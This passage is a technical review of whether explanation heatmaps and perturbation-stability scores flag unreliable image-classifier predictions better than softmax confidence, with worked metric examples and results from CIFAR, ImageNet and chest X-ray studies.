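# Can explanation patterns flag unreliable predictions better than confidence scores?

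## Confidence scores, attribution maps and how an error detector is scored

An attribution method gives each part of a model's input a number for how much that part contributed to one prediction. These numbers can be shown as a heatmap over a photograph or as highlighted words in a sentence. Researchers built these methods so that people could inspect what a model had relied on. Later, researchers proposed computing some property of the map, such as how spread out it is, and using it as a warning that the prediction is wrong. This doesn't require anyone to look at the map or know the true answer. But a classifier already attaches a probability to its answer, and a low probability is also a warning, one that takes little extra computation. An explanation is therefore worth computing for this purpose only if it catches mistakes that the probability misses.

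Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) gave the best-known illustration of the hope that explanations can expose errors that confidence scores miss. Their paper, *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the attribution method LIME. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then labelled a husky in snow as a wolf, and the attribution map highlighted the snow. If the classifier had given "wolf" a probability of 0.95 (an invented figure), a reader could not have spotted the mistake from that score but could have spotted it quickly from the map. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw the maps and 3 afterwards.

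The students were judging a classifier, however, and catching a single wrong prediction is harder. This classifier predicted "wolf" whenever the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom. A real wolf in snow would have produced much the same map, and the prediction would have been right. A person can conclude from a heatmap that highlights snow that the classifier relies on the wrong feature, but not that a particular prediction is wrong.

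### Wrong answers, unfamiliar inputs and attacks

"Unreliable" covers three situations. In failure detection, the input resembles the training data, and the task is to tell the model's wrong predictions from its correct ones without the true labels. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection concerns inputs from a source or class missing from the training data, such as a photograph of a house number given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. An adversarial input is one that someone has altered slightly to make the model err.

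A score that does well at failure detection can fail at OOD detection for a reason that Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, set out mathematically. Let a mistake cost 1 and a rejected prediction cost c. The best rule for failure detection accepts an input x when its most likely class has probability of at least 1 − c:

max P(y | x) ≥ 1 − c

The best rule for OOD detection ignores the classes and compares densities. It accepts x when

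p(x | in) / p(x | out) > (1 − π) / π

where p(x | in) is the density of such inputs in the training distribution, p(x | out) their density among OOD inputs, and π the share of normal inputs in the stream.

The rules can flag very different inputs. Suppose the inputs of one class are normally distributed around −2 and those of the other around +2, both with standard deviation 1, and the classes are equally common. At x = 0 the two classes are equally likely, so a failure detector should flag the input because any prediction has a 50% chance of being wrong, although inputs near 0 are not unusual. At x = 10 the second class is e⁴⁰ times likelier than the first, so the correct probability is practically 1, but an OOD detector should flag the input because the training data contain almost nothing near it.

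The conflict also appears in training. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of one network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One copy had ordinary training, and the other used CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix copy was better at detecting that handwritten digits were unlike its training data, but worse at separating its own mistakes from its correct predictions. Li and colleagues therefore give each input two scores, each with its own threshold, and accept a prediction only if both scores pass. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) likewise found that better OOD detection or better calibration did not necessarily improve the detection of errors on familiar inputs.

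### Scoring a detector

In all three tasks, a score ranks cases from most to least trustworthy, and a threshold separates the cases to trust from the rest. For example, suppose a model makes six predictions. Four are correct, with confidence 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and two are wrong, with confidence 0.92 and 0.60.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Four correct and two wrong predictions make eight pairs. The mistake at 0.92 scores higher than two of the correct predictions and the mistake at 0.60 scores higher than none, so confidence ranks six of the eight pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the score ranks cases backwards. For OOD and adversarial detection, normal inputs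 replace correct predictions and abnormal inputs replace wrong ones.

The false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95) is the share of wrong predictions that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of the correct ones pass. With only four correct predictions, all four must pass, so the threshold is 0.70 and one of the two mistakes also passes, giving an FPR95 of 50%. Some authors treat errors as the thing to detect, and their FPR95 is the share of correct predictions that a detector stops when it catches 95% of the errors. Others fix the false-alarm rate and report the detection rate. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) does this for whole batches of data, allowing alarms on 5% of normal batches and reporting how many shifted batches the detector finds. Anyone comparing two papers has to check what each one counts as a detection and which rate it fixes.

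A system can use such scores to accept its most trusted predictions and pass the rest to a person. Coverage is the share it accepts, and selective risk is the error rate within that share. The third metric, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), averages selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Ranked by confidence, the six predictions are correct, correct, wrong, correct, correct, wrong. As the system accepts one to six of them, the selective risk is 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/3, which averages 0.186. A mistake near the top of the ranking raises the AURC more than one near the bottom because it stays in the accepted group as coverage grows.

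Even a perfect ranking, which puts the two mistakes last, has an AURC of 0.089, because the AURC eventually counts every prediction. This minimum depends only on the model's accuracy, so a more accurate model can have a better AURC despite a worse ranking. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, therefore subtract the minimum and report the excess, which is 0.097 here.

### Confidence scores

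A classifier with K classes ends in K raw scores, the logits z₁ to z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax converts logits of 4, 2 and 1 into probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The maximum softmax probability (MSP), the standard confidence baseline, is the largest of these, 0.844. The logit margin is the gap between the two highest logits, here 2. Predictive entropy, −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, and here it is 0.76 bits.

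These scores mostly rank predictions in the same order. In a ten-class image experiment in *ShiftGuard* (2026), the rank correlation between MSP and entropy rounded to 1.000. The scores are also hard to outperform. Jaeger, Lüth and Klein (2022) found in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that a simple softmax score performed best overall in a large comparison.

The energy score, E = −ln Σ_j exp(z_j), uses the same logits and equals −4.17 in the example. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 5, because energy keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax cancels. That level tends to be higher for familiar inputs, so *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed energy as an OOD score. On a WideResNet (a type of image network) with CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative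 of CIFAR-100, it cut the average FPR95 by 18.03% compared with softmax confidence. But the level of the logits is a poor guide to whether the model was right to rank the top class above the runner-up. When Zhu and colleagues used energy to find the mistakes of a WideResNet on the same dataset, energy had an AUROC of 0.905, against 0.931 for MSP.

Mahalanobis distance uses the feature vector f from the layer just before the logits, rather than the logits themselves. Each class c has a mean feature vector μ_c in the training data, and a covariance matrix Σ describes how much the features usually vary in each direction. The distance to class c is √((f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)), and the score is the smallest distance over all classes. A large score suggests an OOD input.

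Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared these baselines on 14 CIFAR-10 networks. They attacked images with projected gradient descent, which changes the pixels step by step in the direction that most increases the model's error, within a limit of 2 or 8 brightness levels out of 255. The OOD images were house numbers, which look nothing like CIFAR-10 images, and CIFAR-100 photographs, which are fairly similar to them. The table gives the AUROC for separating ordinary images from attacked and OOD images.

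| Score | Attack, limit 2 | Attack, limit 8 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.370 | 0.023 | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Energy | 0.366 | 0.022 | 0.889 | 0.853 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.723 | 0.875 | 0.889 | 0.801 |

Confidence (MSP) works well on OOD images but fails on attacked ones. It scores 0.023 there, ranking nearly every attacked image above the clean ones, because the attack makes the model assign very high confidence to the wrong class. A new detector can therefore beat MSP on attacked images without being good at detecting them.

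### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the share of predictions that are correct, so 80% of the answers given at 0.8 are right. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Predictions are sorted into bins by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, weighted by bin size. Networks tend to be overconfident. The network in *ShiftGuard*, for example, had a mean MSP of 0.981 and an accuracy of 92.4%.

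A well-calibrated classifier can still be a poor error detector. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because all its predictions tie. Halving every confidence value ruins good calibration but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the ranking stays the same. Zhu and colleagues found that focal loss, a training method that gives less weight to easy examples, cut the ECE of a network on CIFAR-100 from 14.98% to 5.66%, while its AUROC for failure detection fell slightly, from 0.849 to 0.846.

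Temperature scaling, the most common repair for calibration, divides all logits by one number T chosen on held-out data. With T = 2, the top probability in the example above falls from 0.844 to 0.63. Kalita and Singh write that this leaves the ranking by MSP unchanged, which is true for two classes. With three or more, it can reorder predictions, as Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*. For example, logits of (3, 2, −10) give an MSP of 0.73 and logits of (3, 1.2, 1.2) give 0.75. At T = 2 the order reverses, with MSPs of 0.62 and 0.55, because the higher temperature raises the combined probability of two weaker classes more than the probability of one stronger class.

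Temperature scaling has little effect on how well confidence ranks errors. In six tests by Zhu and colleagues, AUROC rose by less than 0.003 even when they chose the temperature on the test set, and it fell slightly in all six when they chose it on a validation set. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that moderate content, accordingly evaluates calibration and error ranking separately. If an explanation score beats "calibrated confidence" on AUROC and the calibration was temperature scaling, it has beaten a baseline almost identical to raw confidence.

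An ensemble is a stronger baseline, which averages the probabilities of several networks that started training from different random weights. Two inputs may both have an MSP of 0.9 in the first network, but if the other networks agree on one input and disagree on the other, the averaged scores will differ. Among the methods Rabanser and Papernot tried on CIFAR-100, ensembles of five networks came closest to a perfect ranking. This requires training five networks and running all five on each input.

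### Attribution methods

S_c(x) is the model's score for class c on input x, and R_i is the contribution of input feature i, such as one pixel, to that score. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines an attribution map as the set of all R_i.

Leave-one-out is the most direct method. It sets a feature to zero, runs the model again and records the drop in the score, R_i = S_c(x) − S_c(x with x_i = 0). This requires one run per feature. It also misses duplicated evidence, because removing only one of two pixels that carry the same information barely changes the score. If the method hides whole patches instead of pixels, the map depends on the patch size.

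An input gradient, |∂S_c/∂x_i|, measures how fast the score would change if the feature changed slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all features. This sensitivity can differ greatly from a feature's contribution to the score. Suppose a formula predicts the value of two investments as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with 1,000 in the first and 10 in the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment looks more important. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives contributions of 1,050 and 100, so the first looks more important. Both answers are correct because they measure different things, so disagreement between two attribution methods doesn't necessarily mean the prediction is wrong.

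Integrated gradients extend the second calculation to curved functions. The method starts from a baseline input x̄, often all zeros, moves in a straight line to x, and averages the gradient along the way:

R_i = (x_i − x̄_i) × average of ∂S_c/∂x_i between x̄ and x

The contributions then add up to S_c(x) − S_c(x̄), a property called completeness.

LIME doesn't need access to the model's internals. For an image, it greys out random groups of patches, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. Because the patches are chosen at random, two runs can give different maps.

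*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory. It treats the features as players who together produce the prediction, and credits each with its average effect over every order in which they could be added. Suppose the output is 0.2 with neither of two features known, 0.5 with A alone, 0.4 with B alone and 0.9 with both. A adds 0.3 if it is added first and 0.5 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.4. B adds 0.2 or 0.4, so its value is 0.3. The two values sum to 0.7, the full rise in the output. The number of combinations grows so fast with the number of features that exact values are impractical to compute for most models, so SHAP approximates them. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) gives the problem's complexity as NP-hard.

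Grad-CAM suits convolutional image networks, whose last layers hold a coarse grid of features in many channels. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, adds up the weighted channels and keeps only the positive values. The result is a blurry map of regions. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026), one network's grid had 10 × 10 cells for a 320 × 320 pixel image.

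Completeness means that the contributions in a map add up to the class score minus a constant, so their total adds no information beyond the logit. SHAP has the same property. Chapagai and colleagues show that Grad-CAM maps also have it, before negative values are discarded, in networks that average the grid before the final layer. Any information these maps add to the confidence score for detecting errors must therefore come from where the attribution lies and how it spreads.

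### From a map to one number

Saliency entropy measures the spread. Take the absolute value of each attribution, divide by the total so that the shares a_i sum to one, and compute

H = −Σ a_i log₂ a_i

A four-pixel attribution map with shares 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has an entropy of about 1.36 bits. The entropy would be 0 if one pixel held all the attribution, and 2 bits, the maximum, if all four held equal shares. The maximum is log₂ of the number of cells, which is 6.6 bits for a 10 × 10 grid and 15.6 bits for a 224 × 224 pixel image, so entropies from different methods or resolutions are comparable only after each is divided by its maximum.

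Entropy doesn't depend on where the attribution falls. Moving the 0.7 from the husky's face to the snow leaves H at 1.36 bits, so saliency entropy would not have revealed what alarmed the students. A score that depends on position requires a reference for where attribution should fall. Chapagai and colleagues outline the chest in each X-ray and compute enrichment, the share of attribution inside the outline divided by the share of the image it covers. If the chest fills 60% of the image and receives 90% of the attribution, enrichment is 1.5, compared with 1 for a uniform map. Explanation consistency, a third kind of score, measures how similar the attributions for one prediction stay across small input changes, explanation methods or retrained models.

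For each of these numbers, it isn't clear in advance whether a high or a low value signals an error. Low confidence means doubt by definition, but a spread-out map could accompany a mistake (the model found nothing definite) or a correct prediction (it used the whole object). Someone has to determine the direction from labelled examples, and it may not hold for other data.

### Better alone or useful together

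Now give each of the six predictions an explanation score as well, scaled so that higher means more trustworthy.

| Prediction | Confidence | Explanation score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.49 |
| Correct | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.35 |
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| Correct | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Wrong | 0.92 | 0.10 | 1.02 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1.25 |
| **AUROC** | **0.75** | **0.625** | **1.0** |

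The explanation score ranks the correct prediction above the mistake in five of the eight pairs, for an AUROC of 0.625. That is worse than confidence, but the sum of the two scores ranks every correct prediction above both mistakes. Compared with confidence alone, the sum lowers AURC from 0.186 to its minimum of 0.089 and FPR95 from 50% to zero. It does so because the two scores fail on different cases. The confident mistake has a very suspicious map, and the mistake with a normal-looking map has low confidence.

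These numbers are invented, and real scores can just as easily go the other way. A second score that merely copied confidence would have a respectable AUROC of 0.75 by itself and add nothing. Shin and Kim found something close to this among scores that measure how far an image's features lie from the training data. Comparing an image with its predicted class, instead of with the whole training set, raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the distance score was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with MSP. In *ShiftGuard*, adding a feature-distance score to confidence and entropy made error detection worse. An explanation score should therefore be judged by the information it adds, meaning the improvement over confidence alone when the explanation score is added.

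Adding raw scores, as in the table, makes sense only if they are on the same scale, and an entropy in bits is not on the same scale as a probability. Shin and Kim convert each score to a percentile, which is the share of correct validation predictions that look no more trustworthy than the prediction being scored. They then combine the two percentiles as w ln s₁ + (1 − w) ln s₂ and choose the single weight w on validation data. Fitting only one number limits how closely the combination can be tailored to the validation set. The weight still has to be tested on predictions that were not used to choose it, because with six cases and a free choice of weight, almost any second score can be made to look useful.

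## When a second score adds to confidence: perturbation tests on image classifiers

Most proposed replacements for MSP detect errors no better than MSP does in benchmarks. Jaeger and colleagues built their benchmark, FD-Shifts, because earlier papers had usually tested a new score on only one kind of failure. It covers six image collections, including wildlife-camera photographs and microscope slides of tissue, with corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. On ordinary wildlife photographs, MSP had an AURC of 0.062 (lower is better), while three scores that need special training had 0.096, 0.101 and 0.143. Two of those three beat MSP on tissue slides, but neither beat it on all six collections. Mahalanobis distance beat MSP when a network trained on house numbers received photographs of animals and vehicles (0.049 against 0.053), but did worse on corrupted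 CIFAR-100 images (0.083 against 0.069).

A carelessly computed baseline can make a new score look better than it is. Computers usually store probabilities in 32 bits, which rounds numbers extremely close to 1 to exactly 1. Logit margins of 20 and 30 both give a stored MSP of 1, so the two predictions tie. For a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.859 with 32-bit numbers and 0.949 with 64-bit numbers. An explanation score that broke those ties could seem to add a lot of information when it only made up for the rounding.

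Benchmarks on other data gave similar results. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* compared nine scores on six types of medical image and found that none consistently outperformed a simple softmax baseline.

Networks differ in how well their confidence ranks errors. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) examined 523 classifiers of ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. One vision transformer reached 99% accuracy on the 47% of images it was most confident about, but a competing convolutional network could not reach 99% at any coverage. Much of this difference may be fixable using the logits alone. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) tuned more than 20 logit-based methods on 84 ImageNet classifiers. Afterward, classifiers of similar accuracy ranked their errors about equally well, including some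 that had been very bad at it. Their logits already contained the information needed, but the original confidence score had not extracted it. An explanation score can therefore improve on a weak MSP without adding any information beyond what is in the logits.

### Testing whether a prediction survives small changes

Another way to look for evidence that confidence lacks is to alter the image slightly and run the classifier again. A prediction that flips when the picture rotates by two degrees looks fragile. Kalita and Singh apply six mild changes: a 2° rotation, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint random noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. Label stability S is the share of the six versions on which the predicted label stays the same. Confidence deviation D is the average change in the top probability. The consistency score averages the two, with D reversed so that higher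 means steadier:

C = ½S + ½(1 − D)

If one of the six versions flips the label and the top probability moves by 0.06 on average, then S = 0.833 and C = 0.887. This score measures only the prediction's stability. The attribution map behind a prediction can change while the label stays the same, so the stability of explanations needs separate tests.

The experiment is useful here because it comes with a theory of when a second score can help, and most of that theory also applies to explanation scores.

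### The flip inequality

Let γ be the logit margin on the unaltered image and Δ the list of changes in the logits that one alteration causes. Before the alteration, the top class leads any rival class j by at least γ. Afterwards its lead is

(z_top − z_j) + (Δ_top − Δ_j)

The label flips only if this lead falls to zero or below for some rival, which requires γ ≤ Δ_j − Δ_top. The difference between two numbers is never more than √2 times the square root of the sum of their squares, and that root cannot exceed ‖Δ‖, the length of the whole list of changes. Therefore a flip implies

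γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

Logits of 4, 2 and 1 have a margin of 2. If blurring changes them by −0.8, +0.5 and +0.1, then ‖Δ‖ is 0.95 and √2 ‖Δ‖ is 1.34. That is less than 2, so the label cannot flip, and the new logits are 3.2, 2.5 and 1.1. Changes of −1, +1 and 0 make √2 ‖Δ‖ exactly 2 and tie the top two classes, so no constant smaller than √2 would work. √2 ‖Δ‖ can also exceed the margin without the label flipping. A change of +3 in the top logit alone gives 4.24, but it widens the margin to 5.

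The inequality also lets Kalita and Singh certify a prediction as stable without altering its image. They alter 1,000 unlabelled images, record the largest value of √2 ‖Δ‖ for each, and choose a threshold that about 95% of these values do not exceed. A new image passes if its margin is above the threshold. As long as new images come from the same source, the chance that an image passes but its prediction flips is at most 5%. The observed rate never exceeded 0.3% in 84 runs. On average, 23% of images passed, and the classifier was right on 98.9% of them, compared with 82.6% of the rest. The share that passed ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on an easier set of photographs. Still, if the margin alone can identify many of the stable predictions, stability may mostly duplicate the information in the margin.

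### The redundancy condition

Whether a label flips depends on the clean logits (those for the unaltered image) and on how far the alteration moves them. Anyone with the classifier's output already has the clean logits, so consistency can contribute only through the movement. Let Z be 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let z be the clean logits. Suppose that among images with the same z, the movements are independent of Z. Then

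P(Z = 1 | z, S, D) = P(Z = 1 | z)

No score built from z, S and D can give a better ranking than the probability on the right.

Suppose a classifier produces identical logits for 100 images and gets 80 right. If 24 of the 80 correct predictions and 6 of the 20 wrong ones flip under perturbation, the flip rate is 30% in both groups. Of the 30 flipped predictions, 24 are correct. That is 80%, the same as for the full set, so a flip doesn't help us judge whether a prediction is correct. If instead 16 of the correct predictions and 12 of the wrong ones flip, only 57% of the flipped predictions are correct, against 89% of the stable ones, so stability helps distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones with the same logits.

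The condition limits how well a combination can perform, and a fitted combination can perform much worse than that limit. In *ShiftGuard*, adding feature distance to a logistic model of MSP and entropy lowered its AUROC for error detection from 0.924 to 0.881. Among the 5,000 most trusted of 10,000 predictions, the number of errors rose from 8 to 34. An ideal combination would have given the distance no weight if it didn't help. The most confident predictions may differ so little in MSP that a little noise from the distance could reorder them, but the study did not test this explanation. The result comes from one training run with a simple distance measure.

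### What carries over to attribution maps

The proof also holds if S and D are replaced with saliency entropy or any other attribution statistic, because it does not depend on altering images. If the statistic is independent of correctness among images with the same clean logits, it cannot improve on those logits. Chapagai and colleagues run the corresponding test on chest X-rays by adding an attribution statistic to a model that already contains the margin.

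The flip inequality ties label stability to the margin in every classifier, which is a reason to expect stability to be redundant with confidence. No comparable inequality ties the entropy of an attribution map to the margin, so if prediction stability fails to add to confidence, that is weak evidence against saliency entropy, which has to be measured separately.

Some attribution statistics overlap with confidence for a mathematical reason. In a classifier with two classes, the gradient of the top probability p equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit margin. The factor is 0.24 when p is 0.6 and 0.0099 when p is 0.99. If the margin is equally sensitive to the pixels in both cases, the gradient map of the more confident prediction is about 24 times fainter. A detector that used the total size of the map would therefore partly measure confidence. Scaling the map to sum to one, as saliency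 entropy does, removes the factor.

The ceiling applies to the best use of all the logits, and MSP is only one number computed from them, so a score can improve on MSP without adding information to the logits. Suppose that "cat" at 0.9 is wrong more often than "lorry" at 0.9, and that attribution maps for "cat" predictions are more spread out. Saliency entropy would then improve on MSP just by indicating the predicted class, which the logits already give. A strict test would give the baseline the predicted class, or all the logits, before crediting the map with any improvement.

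### Results on ordinary images

Kalita and Singh ran 201 evaluations on everyday photographs, scenes and retinal scans, most of them using 1,000 images. "Frozen" networks in the table keep the features they learned from ImageNet, and only a new final layer learns the task. The figures are AUROCs for separating correct from wrong predictions.

| Networks | Runs | MSP | Consistency | Label stability alone |
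|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen mixed architectures | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles of five final layers | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

Consistency performed worse than MSP in every family. On the frozen convolutional networks the deficit was 0.057, with a 95% interval of 0.043 to 0.073, and computing consistency took 8 to 15 times as long as a single prediction.

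Adding label stability to a logistic model with MSP and the margin raised AUROC by only 0.001. Adding confidence deviation as well left AUROC 0.001 lower than with confidence alone. Label stability also did not help identify confident mistakes, which MSP misses. Among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.9, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, compared with 0.773 for the margin.

The redundancy condition offers an explanation, which Kalita and Singh tested by sorting the images of each run into ten groups of similar margin. Within these groups, the size of the logit change separated correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC of only 0.515 and did better than chance in 37 of 84 runs. Mild alterations moved the logits of correct and incorrect predictions by similar amounts, and whether the label flipped depended mainly on the margin.

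Averaging the classifier's confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each image did improve on MSP for the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.939 against 0.920. It made no difference on the thirteen mixed architectures. Kalita and Singh interpret this to mean that averaging gives a better estimate of the correct probabilities, whereas counting disagreements gives a noisier one. But the gain could also come from evidence in the mirrored copies that is missing from the original logits, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

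The retinal scans show a kind of mistake that stability cannot catch. A frozen network classified 63% of them correctly but kept its label on 91% of the altered versions. It recognised only 12% of the scans showing drusen, deposits under the retina, and its wrong answers on those scans were as stable as any others. Scans with drusen made up a quarter of the test images but only 8% of the training images, so the network had learned to predict more common conditions.

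Kalita and Singh reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the training pictures of birds and cats. The network then recognised 9% of birds and cats, but label stability on those classes stayed at 0.82, so a network that has learned the wrong rule can still apply it consistently.

### Noise and attacks

The redundancy condition should fail when something has distorted the clean logits. Two images can then have the same logits even though one prediction depends on the object and the other on the distortion. An alteration that removes the distortion will affect the two predictions differently.

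On CIFAR-10 images with four types of added noise, the networks' mean confidence exceeded their accuracy by 0.38, and consistency beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Blurring was the most useful of the six alterations. On its own it reached an AUROC of 0.878, against 0.753 for the margin, presumably because blurring removes some of the noise and so exposes predictions that depended on it. Across 19 types of corruption, adding consistency to confidence tended to help more when the networks were more overconfident (rank correlation 0.88).

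The benefit transferred poorly to types of corruption missing from the training images. On noisy images, the combined model beat confidence by 0.13 when trained on labelled images with the same type of noise, but by only 0.009 when trained on clean images only and 0.002 when trained on every family of corruption except noise. On blurred images, after training on the other families, it did worse than confidence by 0.046. The plain consistency score needs no such training, so a system might switch to it for noisy images if it had a way to recognise them. On all 19 corruptions together, however, consistency was slightly worse than MSP (0.828 against 0.835).

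The advantage was largest for deliberate attacks. The table gives AUROCs for separating clean images from images altered by projected gradient descent. Results are listed by the largest change in brightness the attack was allowed to make, in levels out of 255. "Feature movement" is how far the six alterations move the network's last feature vector.

| Score | Limit 2 | Limit 4 | Limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
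| MSP | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Consistency | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Feature movement | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

Kalita and Singh predicted before the experiment that consistency would beat MSP here, and it did in all 42 runs at every limit. But Mahalanobis distance, which needs no altered copies, matched consistency at a limit of 4 and beat it at 8. Feature movement beat both at every limit, which suggests that converting the network's response into labels and probabilities loses useful evidence. Consistency did not have the same advantage over MSP on OOD images, where confidence still works. On house numbers, it reached 0.841, against 0.890 for MSP.

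These attacks did not take the detector into account. Kalita and Singh also tested attacks designed to keep the new prediction stable under the six alterations. At a limit of 4, the ordinary attack changed 98% of predictions, and consistency detected the altered images with an AUROC of 0.81. When the attacker put heavy weight on stability, the AUROC fell to 0.09, but only 6% of attacks still changed the prediction. With a moderate weight, 70% of attacks changed the prediction and the AUROC was 0.67. An attacker can therefore weaken detection substantially while still changing most predictions, and detectors based on attribution maps need the same kind of test.

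### Which feature-space signals survive combination

Consistency gets its extra information by running the classifier again, while Shin and Kim look for it in the feature vector that the network has already computed. MSP compresses this vector into one number. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the vector has 768 features. At any point, a small movement in one direction changes MSP, while small movements in the other 767 independent directions have almost no effect on it. Anything that adds information to MSP must vary along those other directions, but most variation there could still be irrelevant to errors.

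Their detector, CANARY, takes the features of correctly classified training images and finds the 512 directions in which these vary most. It removes those directions from a new image's features, on the theory that they mostly separate the classes and that MSP already reflects them. It then measures the distance from what remains, the residual, to the 100th-nearest residual among correctly classified training images of the predicted class. A large distance means that the image is unusual for that class. Finally, CANARY converts this distance and MSP to percentiles and combines them using weights.

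They tested it on 77 sets of altered or unusual ImageNet pictures, including corrupted photographs, drawings and photographs that are especially hard to classify. The table shows the average AUROC over these sets, with networks ordered by how well MSP ranked errors on ordinary images.

| Network | MSP, ordinary images | Weight on MSP | MSP, 77 sets | CANARY, 77 sets | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
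| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.0008 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.95 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.0012 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.0045 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.80 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.0079 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.0088 |

The gain grows as the baseline gets worse. When MSP misranks more pairs of correct and wrong predictions, a second signal can correct more of them, and tuning on validation data tends to give it more weight. To check whether differences in architecture were responsible, Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final stage of training. The version with an MSP AUROC of 0.878 gained 0.0008, and the one with 0.865 gained 0.0042. This fits the pattern, but different training can also change the features, so two versions can't establish that the quality of MSP was the cause.

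CANARY matched or improved on MSP's excess AURC in 382 of 385 tests (77 for each of the five networks), and its largest loss in AUROC was 0.0002. Large losses are unlikely because the combination rule gives MSP 95% of the weight where the residual adds little. But the rule doesn't make every second score safe to add. Shin and Kim used it with a score that measures how poorly a compressed version of the features reconstructs the original. That score alone had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.75, well above chance, but adding it to MSP made the ranking worse in six of eight cases, by up to 0.027.

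It is less clear which part of CANARY supplies the new information. Shin and Kim emphasise removing the main directions, but varying the share of directions removed from none to 90% changed the combined AUROC by at most 0.0021. Comparing an image with its own predicted class seems to matter more on difficult natural photographs, where the version that used the whole training set as its reference gained less and, on ViT-B/16, did worse than MSP.

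The results on ViT-B/16 also show how the redundancy condition differs from a comparison with MSP. That network turns 768 features into 1,000 logits, so its final layer need not lose any information. If it loses none, the logits determine the features, and CANARY's distance is a function of the logits. It can still beat MSP, but not the best possible use of the logits. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so its final layer must discard some information, yet the gain there was only 0.0012. Evidently, features can contain information that the logits lack without much of it being about errors.

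CANARY also misses any confident mistake whose features look typical of the wrong class, because such an image is no farther from its neighbours in that class than a correctly classified image is.

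## Heatmaps and wrong findings on chest X-rays from new hospitals

A classifier can make a confident mistake because it relies on the wrong part of an image. For example, a chest X-ray network might learn to recognise the label that one hospital's technicians place near the patient's shoulder. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps reveal a classifier's mistakes on X-rays from a new hospital.

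They trained two networks, the convolutional DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They tested both on 21,834 other NIH X-rays, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network checked every image for up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and made a separate decision on each finding, for a total of 303,768 decisions per network.

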